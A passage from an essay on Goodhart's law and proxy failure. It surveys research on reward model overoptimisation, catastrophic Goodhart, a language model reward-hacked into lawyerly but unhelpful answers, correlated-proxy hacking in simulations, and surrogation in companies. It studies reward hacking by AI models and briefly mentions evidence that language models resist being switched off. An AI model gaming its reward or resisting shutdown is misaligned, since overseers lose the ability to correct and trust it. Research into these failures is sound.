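| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation among top scorers turns negative |
| No lower limit | Heaviest tail where the true value is worst | The average true value can fall without limit |

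They call it *weak* Goodhart when further selection is useless and *strong* Goodhart when it is harmful. The negative correlations may seem odd, since the error is independent of the true value. But among items that score above a cut-off m, an item with a low true value g must have had a large error to get there. For a power law, the amount by which an error is likely to exceed a threshold grows in proportion to the threshold. The expected score of such an item is

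m + (m − g) / (β − 2),

where β is the exponent of the power law, which they take to be greater than 3. This gets larger as g gets smaller, so above the cut-off the worse items tend to have the higher scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are heavy-tailed and a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than the top 49% of items may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely, they suggest, would take a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, a correlation of only 0.71 still makes the top 1% much better than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own results also vary widely. In one illustration where the true values follow a power law too, selection becomes harmful only at about the top one in four million items.

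El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user. The measure they used to compare the versions underestimated how far the user's tastes would drift towards content the user had already seen. Measured and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the best measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986. The best true score was 56,539. They present this as suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real recommenders.

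Independence is a strong assumption, because the causes of error in a measure are often connected to what it measures. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that when the true value and the error are both normal, and the true value varies more than the error, the correlation among top scorers goes to zero while their average true value keeps rising, with or without dependence. They call this *benign* Goodhart. They also studied a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the true value is small. There, strict selection drives the true value down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is *lighter*, so the heaviness of the tail alone doesn't determine the outcome.

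In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these results to argue for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They take the theorems to suggest that the effect of selection depends mainly on how thick the error's tail is relative to the true value's. Selection stays useful if the true value has the heavier tail, and becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail thickens. They acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Nobody can write down exactly what developers want from a general-purpose system, so nobody can measure the error's tail or tell in advance where optimisation will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues conclude that the harmful case is a plausible default, because a system can go wrong in many ways that its training objective does not constrain.

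Their premise is a better reason for caution than for this conclusion. If nobody can measure the tail, we don't know that it is heavy. However, developers can measure the tails of the scores they use in training.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers of language models often use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To stop the language model from exploiting the reward model's errors, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed, in units called nats.

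Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a penalty on KL divergence from the original model may not help if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. They construct a model that behaves almost exactly like the original but, with probability c/t, gives an answer with reward above a very high threshold t. These rare answers add at least c to the average reward. As t rises, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, because extreme rewards are not very improbable in a heavy-tailed distribution.

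Suppose the original model's average reward is zero, its chance of exceeding a large reward t is 1/t³, and someone wants to raise the average to at least 10. With t at 1,000, a new model can do this by exceeding t in 1% of its answers, and its divergence from the original is about 0.15 nats. With t at a million, it can do this by exceeding t in one of every 100,000 answers, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the rewards had instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average to 10 would have required a divergence of at least 50 nats.

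When the extreme rewards come from errors, the new model's usefulness falls back to where it was before training, even though its average reward is excellent. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". But they also proved that if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty enough can make the true value as high as anyone likes.

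The first theorem proves that such models exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined the rewards that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of pieces of text, some random and some written by a language model. Most of the rewards looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text with unusually high rewards. They estimated that a model that, 1% of the time, produced the best text they found would diverge from the original by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These tests measured only the reward, without any ground truth, so they are indirect evidence about its errors. A stronger search might also have found more extreme cases.

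Light tails are not enough without independence. Kwa and colleagues imagine a measure that is exactly right about very good and very bad items and erratic about middling ones, whose true values lie within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors are normal and average zero at every true value. The highest scores nevertheless go to lucky middling items, because no item is good enough to earn such a score honestly. (They give the expected true value of the top scorers as 0 in the limit. It should be 1, since the better middling items need less luck, but either way it stops rising.)

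### Experiments with a "gold" reward model

The best-known measurements of the effect are now several model generations old. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as it optimises against a reward model. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

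They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model generates n answers and they keep the one with the highest proxy score, as the admissions officer did. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and set the original model's gold score to zero. The curves that fitted best were

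R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at d = α/β the gold score is back to that of the original model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to a thousand answers and then tested it successfully on up to sixty thousand.

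Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

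If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the formula for E[G | M = m] would apply and the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. Because the gold score eventually falls instead, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must be of some other kind or that another mechanism is at work. Kwa and colleagues, who had found light tails, suspect that the errors depend on the true value. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a reason why they might in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Strong optimisation leads to kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate the score. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal mechanism, and it seems the most likely explanation because it accounts for both the early rise and the later fall.

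The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement. The experiment measured how far smaller reward models diverge from the gold model, and people might have disagreed with its highest scores. The gold model was also perfectly consistent, unlike human judges.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Its ground truth was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d did about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. Without such a law,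 developers can't calculate how many more comparisons they would need to optimise further by a given amount.

### Training a model to sound like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion parameters, to answer legal questions. Their proxy reward was a formula rather than a learned model, and it gave points for citations, legal jargon and length, but none for being right. They also calculated a true reward on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, scoring each response +1 if it was right, −1 if it was wrong and 0 if it gave no answer. They used this true reward only to monitor the training.

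During training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. On 320 questions outside the training set, the results changed as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

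The true reward stayed flat, so it doesn't show most of this change. It was near zero at first because right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out, and near zero at the end because the model seldom answered. The improvement on the questions it did answer is based on only about 35 responses, and on a smaller test set the figure fell.

The experiment is weaker evidence about selection than the curves suggest. The proxy and the true reward had almost no correlation during training, and before training the responses that looked most lawyerly were, if anything, slightly less likely to be correct. The experiment therefore shows what a model does when its reward has almost nothing to do with the goal, whereas the small reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiment were good measures that optimisation made worse. Sahoo and Shenk also ran the training only once.

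Response length caused a simpler problem. Sahoo and Shenk limited each response to 256 tokens and told the model to put its answer at the end. The proxy kept rewarding extra words beyond that limit, so the model used all 256 tokens and the answer was often cut off. They acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or just ran out of room, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle it.

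## When does maximising a proxy make the target worse?

Maximising a proxy can do harm even when the proxy is perfectly accurate, because it leaves out something people value. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the example of a university department that wants to do good research and rewards its staff for the number of papers they publish. Even if every paper is counted correctly, the count ignores whether a paper is original or important. Staff have limited time, so they might flood journals with variations of the same paper, increasing the number of publications while the research gets worse.

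### What happens to the things a proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this problem. The model is meant for a person who gives a robot an incomplete description of what she wants, but it fits the department just as well. It has five parts.

- The state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each *feature* that somebody values, such as how many papers the department publishes and how original they are.
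- *True utility* measures how good a state is overall. It rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same.
- *Proxy utility* rises with some of the features and ignores the rest.
- Every feature costs something, and only states within a fixed budget are possible.
- Each feature has a lower bound.

An optimiser then moves through the possible states until proxy utility is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this process settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound in that state.

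1. Suppose the process has settled and originality, which the proxy omits, is still above its lower bound.
2. Reduce originality slightly. The proxy doesn't change, but the state now costs less.
3. Spend the savings on a few more papers. The new state is within the budget and has a higher proxy utility.
4. So the proxy was not yet at its maximum, and the process had not settled.

Nobody in this story has to want less originality. It is enough that originality takes up time that could go into more papers.

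The proof assumes that cutting an omitted feature always frees resources for the proxy. In practice, features sometimes support each other. A factory manager judged only on output still has a reason to look after her workers' health, because sick workers produce less. She would protect their health only as far as doing so raises output, but that may keep it well above the minimum.

### Happiness and beauty

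Neth gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and a state is possible only if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of either feature therefore uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. Dividing the budget equally between them maximises true utility. Then 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10, so x and y are both about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64.

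Now suppose beauty is hard to measure, so somebody maximises happiness alone. x is highest when y = 0. Then 2ˣ = 19, so x and true utility are both about 4.25.

If the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, there is some budget left over. An optimiser that spends this first, and then gives up beauty to buy more happiness, passes through these states:

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
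| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

True utility rises until the spare budget runs out, then falls. At x = 4, a small gain in happiness reduces beauty by four times as much. By the end, the loss is nineteen times the gain, and the optimiser is still increasing happiness.

Someone who starts at (2, 2) reaches the same end point, but her true utility rises from 4 to 4.25. Maximising the proxy is harmful only from some starting points, so a general account of proxy failure has to include the starting point.

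### Compactness

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when maximising an incomplete proxy can make things arbitrarily bad. Their answer is a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. For every level of true utility, the set of states that are within the budget and at least that good, ignoring the lower bounds, must be closed (it includes its own boundary) and bounded (it doesn't go on forever in any direction). Moving far enough in any one direction then either breaks the budget or lowers true utility below the chosen level.

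Compactness has been proved necessary and sufficient for the following result. If an omitted feature can fall far enough, maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility to or below any chosen level, however low.

The example of happiness and beauty meets the condition because happiness can never exceed about 4.32, however much beauty we give up. Giving up beauty without limit therefore lowers true utility without limit. The condition fails if the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Giving up a unit of x then always gains a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the state with the highest proxy utility also has the highest true utility.

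One of Neth's two objections to using Compactness as an account of proxy failure is that the condition can hold when maximising the proxy does no harm. It holds for the person who starts at (2, 2), yet she gains from maximising the proxy because beauty can't fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −1, she would end up with about 3.29 and be worse off than when she started.

He also objects that Compactness rules out any true utility with a floor. If nothing can be worse than the floor, then every state within the budget is at least that good, and those states go on forever because the condition ignores the lower bounds. Suppose we replace x + y with

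1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)),

which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks the states in the same order. The best state doesn't move, and anyone who starts at (3, 3) and maximises happiness still ends up worse off. Yet Compactness no longer holds.

These objections don't refute the theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when losses can be unlimited, and they can't be if utility has a lower bound. But a department worried about its publication count is concerned with ordinary losses, and compactness is a poor test of whether those will occur.

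### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions. One, *Minimal Balance*, is that in every possible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted features at their lower bounds, so if Minimal Balance holds, it can't lead to the highest true utility, though it may still improve on the present state.

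*Actual Balance* holds when some omitted feature is above its lower bound now, and every possible state in which it is at its lower bound is worse than the present state. Maximising the proxy will then eventually make things worse than they were at the start. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever we start. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state without beauty has a value above 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

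To support Minimal Balance, Neth imagines the features as people bargaining over a fixed budget. A reasonable settlement would probably give something to at least one of the people the proxy doesn't represent. He supports Actual Balance with the thought that things are usually the way they are for a reason, so we shouldn't change them radically when we can't measure everything that matters.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its own conclusion. The earlier theorem shows that maximising a proxy ends with the omitted features at their lower bounds, and Actual Balance is the condition that any such state is worse than the current one. But people can judge whether it holds without knowing much about true utility. The department can't write down a formula for good research, but its members could probably agree that no number of worthless papers would make up for losing the good ones they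 write now. They would only have to rank states as better or worse, whereas Compactness can depend on the numbers assigned to the ranked states.

How much the failure matters does depend on the numbers. Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the true utility of the best state minus that of the state where the proxy is highest. In the example this is about 2.4. Finding out how to maximise true utility would be worthwhile if it used up less utility than that. *Actual proxy loss* replaces the best state with the starting state. It is about 1.75 for someone who starts at (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, for someone who starts at (2, 2). On the scale from 0 to 1, the loss from (3, 3) is only about 0.01, so Actual Balance can imply a loss that is too small to care about.

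All these results concern the long run, so without further assumptions about how the optimiser moves, we can't tell from them whether the harm will come next year or in a thousand years. Neth's model also leaves out uncertainty, other people's strategies, and proxies that include every feature but weight them wrongly.

### Proxies that are only correlated with the target

Some proxies share no features with the target, and people use them because they have tended to be correlated with it. Neth points out that the theorem about omitted features still applies to these proxies, since it doesn't require anyone to value the proxy. If we care only about x but maximise y, x is an omitted feature and ends up at its lower bound.

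Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define this kind of proxy more precisely. They start from a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving, such as how people usually drive. A reward is a *correlated proxy* if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy leads to. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. Like Neth's actual proxy loss, this definition compares the result of optimising with what was already happening.

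The definition allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount in situations that hardly ever arise under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted this because stricter definitions exclude nearly every real proxy. They report that when Skalse and colleagues looked for unhackable proxies in 2022, they found that only rescaled versions of the true reward qualified.

In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true aim is to reduce everyone's total travel time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But a program trained to maximise average speed made its cars block the slip roads onto the motorway, which kept motorway traffic moving freely while the drivers behind the blockage were stuck. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a slip road, so the correlation between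 speed and journey time in normal driving gave no information about what would happen if they did.

### Is proxy failure inevitable?

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that proxy failure is an inherent risk in any system that pursues a goal. Neth took the term from them, but they use it more broadly, to mean that a proxy diverges from the goal, even if nobody ends up worse off than before.

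In John and colleagues' account, a *regulator* rewards or selects *agents* on the basis of a proxy. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid people for dead rats, and later for rats' tails. Rats without tails soon appeared in the city, perhaps because people had let them go to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. The authorities couldn't feasibly count the living rats. John and colleagues think most regulators similarly can't observe their goal directly or foresee every consequence, and need a single scale on which to rank the options. Braganza's *Proxyeconomics* (2022) adds that regulators are often short of time. Journal editors, for example, would like to know whether a study can be replicated, but they have to decide whether to publish it before anyone can find out.

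John and colleagues argue that pressure on a proxy arises under two conditions. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, and there must be ways to raise it that don't serve the goal equally well. They expect complex systems to offer more such ways, though they say nobody has tested this rigorously.

Selection can favour a proxy over what it indicates without anyone cheating, or even having a mind. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats. In a case from 1920, 18 newborn Virginia opossums reached a pouch with 13 teats. The slowest newborns die, so if healthy ones are faster, the race to the teats selects for health. But it also selects for strong forearms, and marsupials are born with exceptionally strong ones. A weak infant that has put its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one that has grown evenly. This doesn't show that opossum mothers would raise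 healthier young without the race.

The claim that failure is an inherent *risk* is also weaker than it may sound. John and colleagues accept that many things limit how far a proxy diverges from its target. A company whose internal targets drift too far from making a profit may go bankrupt. Some proxies rise without losing their information, as when every pupil's grade goes up but the best pupils still get the best grades. In biology, some signals are so closely tied to health that an animal can't fake them.

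Commentators on the paper have questioned what counts as a failure. One recasts the problem as adaptive control, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system under changing conditions. On this view, two systems are adjusting to each other, and whether there has been a failure depends on whose perspective we take. Drug addiction, for example, defeats a person's long-term goals even though her dopamine system is working normally. This seems right, but the problem remains, because once we have said whose utility counts, we can still ask whether Actual Balance holds for that utility.

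Another commentator blames the goal. The French had built sewers in tropical Hanoi, which made an ideal home for rats, and no way of counting dead rats could have solved that. More generally, there is no single correct way to measure ideas such as justice, and institutions can survive for centuries with poor measures. This is a more serious challenge to Neth, whose conditions assume that some states are better than others. If the goal is too vague to rank any states, his conditions are neither true nor false. But most goals are not that vague, and nobody in Hanoi thought that having more rats would be a success.

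### The thermostat

Dan Davies points out in *goodhart as epistemologist* that temperature remains a good measure even when a thermostat targets it. Similarly, the number of infections is a very good measure of progress in eliminating smallpox. Davies concludes from Goodhart's law that people should target the thing they care about rather than something they believe is related to it. Central banks have largely done this by targeting inflation itself rather than the quantity of money. Davies sees teaching to the test as a failure to test for the right outcomes.

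Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports Davies up to a point, because their theorem applies only when the proxy omits something. But a thermostat has other advantages. It stops when it reaches a set temperature, whereas an optimiser keeps going. In a normal flat, the boiler can also change the reading only by warming the air, though the landlord who hung a lamp under the thermometer found another way to change it. Officials could likewise reduce the recorded number of smallpox cases by not recording them, and Davies accepts that targeting the right thing doesn't prevent this kind of gaming.

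His advice is harder to follow when people care about several things at once. A thermostat will hold a room at 20 degrees even with the window open, but the tenant who pays for the gas may prefer a colder room to a higher bill. The advice also doesn't help people who chose a proxy because they couldn't measure what they cared about.

### Changing the proxy or adding others

Neth argues that someone can satisfy the axioms of decision theory and still maximise a bad proxy. The axioms require her preferences to be consistent (if she prefers a to b and b to c, she must prefer a to c), but the preferences can be for anything. Neth is replying to the suggestion that decision theory lets us avoid proxies. The idea is that anyone who satisfies the axioms acts as if she were maximising some utility function, and she never has to write it down.

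Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as the world changes. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the rate at which true utility rises with the feature, divided by the rate at which the cost rises, which is roughly how much good an extra unit of resources would do if spent on that feature. At x = 4 and y = 2 in Neth's example, beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness, so the agent should stop pursuing happiness alone. They prove that updating the proxy in this way converges on the best state if each new proxy covers the most and least sensitive features and the other features stay fixed. The proof assumes Compactness and some further conditions on the shapes of the utility and cost functions.

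Neth objects that doing this requires measuring every feature and knowing how true utility depends on each, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. It also requires holding constant features that people may be unable to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a less demanding result, in which the proxy covers only the most sensitive features and nobody holds the others fixed. It guarantees some improvement near the starting state, but only if the optimiser wastes nothing and people can update the proxy before the optimiser has changed the world too much. They also show that if the optimiser may be wasteful, turning it off immediately is the only course that is safe in the worst case.

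Using several proxies at once is more practical. In the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Oliver Braganza, one of John's co-authors, calls this almost always useful, especially when the proxies measure different aspects of the goal. If maximising two of them damages something else, the regulator can add a third. But the theorem holds for any proxy that leaves out even one valued feature, so any feature still unmeasured is as exposed as before. Adding proxies also takes time and money. Braganza says his father, who worked in a hospital, saw the number of administrators grow relative to the medical staff.

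Another option is to reward the proxy less. John and colleagues report that in economists' models of pay, the best incentive is weaker when employees can distort the measure of their performance. They think this is why so many companies pay fixed wages.

### Stopping early and staying close

Neth's most promising remedy is to maximise the best available proxy until true utility starts to fall, then stop and look for a better one. In the example, someone who starts at (3, 3) would stop at a true utility of about 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. Someone who starts at (2, 2) would first raise happiness to 4 and stop there with a true utility of 6, instead of carrying on and ending with 4.25. Neither has to measure beauty, because they only need to notice whether things are getting better or worse.

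That can still be difficult. The department may not find out for years that its papers have become less important. Things may also be getting worse for an unrelated reason, in which case stopping would be a mistake. If the optimiser is an AI system, people must also be able to switch it off. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist being switched off, though it is unclear how much of this resistance is role-play.

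Laidlaw and colleagues instead limit how far the optimiser can move from the base policy. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Let P be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy and G the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations. They proved that

G ≥ (P − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies behave. It is the sum of q²/p over all combinations of situation and action, minus one, where p is how often the base policy leads to a combination and q is how often the new policy does. With r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4 instead, the true reward may fall by up to 0.25 standard deviations.

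Because χ² divides by p, it becomes very large when the new policy does things that the base policy almost never did. As the rare rewards become more extreme in the models that Kwa and colleagues constructed, the KL divergence from the original model shrinks but the χ² divergence grows. In the earlier numerical example, χ² would rise from about 100,000 to 100 million, so a penalty on it would rule these models out.

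Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties of both kinds. The table shows the true reward in four of their simulations, where higher is better. (The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.)

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
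| Insulin doses | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

In every case, maximising the proxy alone gave worse results than the base policy, while adding the best penalty gave better results. In the pandemic simulation, though, the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. For the language model, the "true" reward was a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

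The penalty's effect also depended on what it compared. In the insulin simulation, the proxy favoured spending less on insulin. A policy could give doses only slightly smaller than usual at each step and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual doses stayed small even then, and at best it did no better than the base policy. A penalty on unusual glucose levels worked much better.

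These results use the best strength of each penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified by looking at the true reward. Their theorem recommends a strength, but it depends on r, which nobody can calculate without some measurements of the true reward under the base policy. A designer who has those measurements can set the penalty in advance, but one who has only the proxy has to guess how far it is safe to optimise it.

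## Why do people come to treat a measure as the thing measured?

Someone has to keep checking the target in order to stop before a proxy does harm, but people who work with a measure every day often stop checking. A hotel manager may set out to please her guests, start sending them a survey, and a year later talk only about the survey score. She may be pursuing the score on purpose because her bonus depends on it, or she may no longer distinguish a high score from a pleased guest.

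### Gaming and forgetting

In 2014 a whistle-blower in the London police told a parliamentary committee that officers manipulated crime figures to meet targets, for example by recording robberies as "theft snatch". A Chicago detective described how officers could record a house break-in as "trespassing". The Inexact Sciences' *Surrogation*, an essay that takes both cases from a book by the historian Jerry Muller, distinguishes changes in what people do from changes in what they believe or value. An officer who writes "trespassing" is gaming the figures, because he knows that somebody broke into the house.

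Other cases are harder to classify. The essay also retells a story from the sociologist Robert Jackall about a plant that produced a useful by-product at no extra cost. Stored by-product counted against the managers in the company's year-end accounts, so they threw it away. Two months later the price had trebled and they had to buy it from competitors. The managers may have known that throwing it away was wasteful but wanted to protect their figures, or they may have come to think that low inventory was the same thing as thrift.

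People who are gaming a measure should stop when it is no longer rewarded, while people who have forgotten what it was for may keep pursuing it, so changing the rewards is one way to tell them apart.

### Experiments on surrogation

Accounting researchers call it *surrogation* when managers don't fully appreciate that a measure only represents what the company wants, and act as though the measure were that thing. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) introduced the term in *Lost in Translation*, and found in two experiments that people surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several. A hotel chain could apply this by paying managers for return visits and resolved complaints as well as for survey scores.

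Participants kept favouring the measure that had set their pay after the experimenters removed the incentive, and even after they changed it so that favouring the measure cost participants money. Gaming can't explain this persistence, because someone who only wanted the money would have switched. Habit might explain some of it.

Later work has not always distinguished the two. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online workers to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. Each chose one of nine cheaper ways to treat the water, all within the acceptable range but possibly worse for quality. Half received a fixed sum worth $5, and the other half received 20% of what they saved the plant, converted from play money. The choices were numbered from 1 to 9, and higher numbers counted as more surrogation. The average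 was 4.6 on fixed pay and 7.0 on the bonus. Whether the city council was rigid or flexible about costs made no significant difference.

A participant who never confused cheap water with good water would also have chosen a high number on the bonus, because it paid better. So the result is good evidence that people respond to bonuses but weak evidence that they surrogate. Akinyele's example of lecturers who raise grades before student evaluations has the same problem, since such a lecturer surely knows that popularity isn't good teaching. Because the definition says "act as though", it covers both people who confuse the measure with the thing measured and people who knowingly pursue the measure for a reward.

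In a later study, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi and his co-authors report that managers who helped choose the strategy surrogated less. They expected deliberating about the strategy to help too, but found no such effect. They conclude that involvement in the choice appears to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" is too strong, because paying people on several measures had also reduced it in the earlier experiments.

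Surrogation does not require pay either. Paul Black and colleagues (2022) found that people surrogated on a measure they had merely been shown, even when they knew it counted no more towards their pay than other measures. *Surrogation*, a seminar abstract from Erasmus University Rotterdam that probably describes an earlier version of the same work, adds some support for the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart.

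Gaming can also turn into surrogation. Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found that when people's pay depended on a measure, they distorted their decisions in order to raise it, and this then changed their beliefs about how much the measure affects the outcome. He suggests that they were reducing cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. A manager who spends months pushing guests for five-star reviews may find it easier to believe that the reviews keep the hotel full. The effect was larger among people who care a lot about being consistent, which fits his explanation. Bentley also found that having people explain their decisions in words reduced the distortion, and Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* recommends this to companies.

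### Answering an easier question

People can mistake a measure for the thing measured even when no one pays them to. Choi and his co-authors explained this by *attribute substitution*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described in 2002. Someone who faces a hard question answers a related, easier one without noticing the change. For example, someone asked "Are our guests happy?" may instead answer "What was last month's score?" because the score is on the screen.

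On their account, substitution happens when the thing asked about is hard to assess, something related comes readily to mind, and the person's more reflective thinking fails to reject it. A well-known puzzle illustrates the last condition. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though a moment's checking would tell them that the total would then be $1.20. (The ball costs 5 cents.)

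A 1973 study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky gives better evidence that one question can replace another. Participants read a sketch of a graduate student called Tom W., who was intelligent, orderly and rather uncreative. One group ranked nine fields of study by how similar he was to their typical students, and another ranked them by how likely he was to be studying them. The two average rankings had a correlation of 0.97. The number of students in a field ought to affect how likely he was to be studying it, but a third group's estimates of those numbers had a correlation of −0.65 with the likelihood rankings. People seem to have judged likelihood by similarity and ignored how many students each field had.

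Kahneman and Frederick's other well-known example has held up less well. In 1988 Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz asked students how happy they were with life in general and how often they had been on dates. The answers were almost uncorrelated when the happiness question came first, but had a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question came first. The proposed explanation is that students who had just thought about their love lives used their feelings about them to answer the harder question about happiness.

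However, a 2005 review by Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi found that the order of the questions usually made little difference in studies of this kind. In 2018 Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known experiments, retested a 1991 experiment similar to the dating study. The original had found a correlation of 0.32 between people's satisfaction with their lives and with their relationships when they rated their lives first, and 0.67 when they rated their relationships first. In the much larger repetition, the two correlations were nearly equal, and the one for people who rated their lives first was slightly higher. The dating study is therefore a poor basis for any claim about how people judge their happiness, and the case for attribute substitution rests on studies like the one about Tom W.

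Surrogation differs from these examples because somebody has deliberately supplied the easier question. The hotel chain introduced the survey to stand in for its guests' happiness. Managers also see the score for months, so they have far more opportunities to catch the mistake than somebody answering a puzzle. Brain scans give some indirect support to the idea that managers still find the measure easier to think about. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* reports that phrases about measures produced more activity than phrases about strategy in brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones. More activity and longer response times were also associated with less surrogation. This suggests that people can avoid the mistake with effort, though more careful people may simply tend both to think longer and to surrogate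 less.

### Surrogation inside companies

The usual real-world example is the American bank Wells Fargo, whose employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. In an article reprinted in the NZ Herald, Michael Harris and Bill Tayler argue that the bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, and that cross-selling (selling more products to existing customers) was only its way of measuring those relationships. In their view, employees came to treat cross-selling as the strategy.

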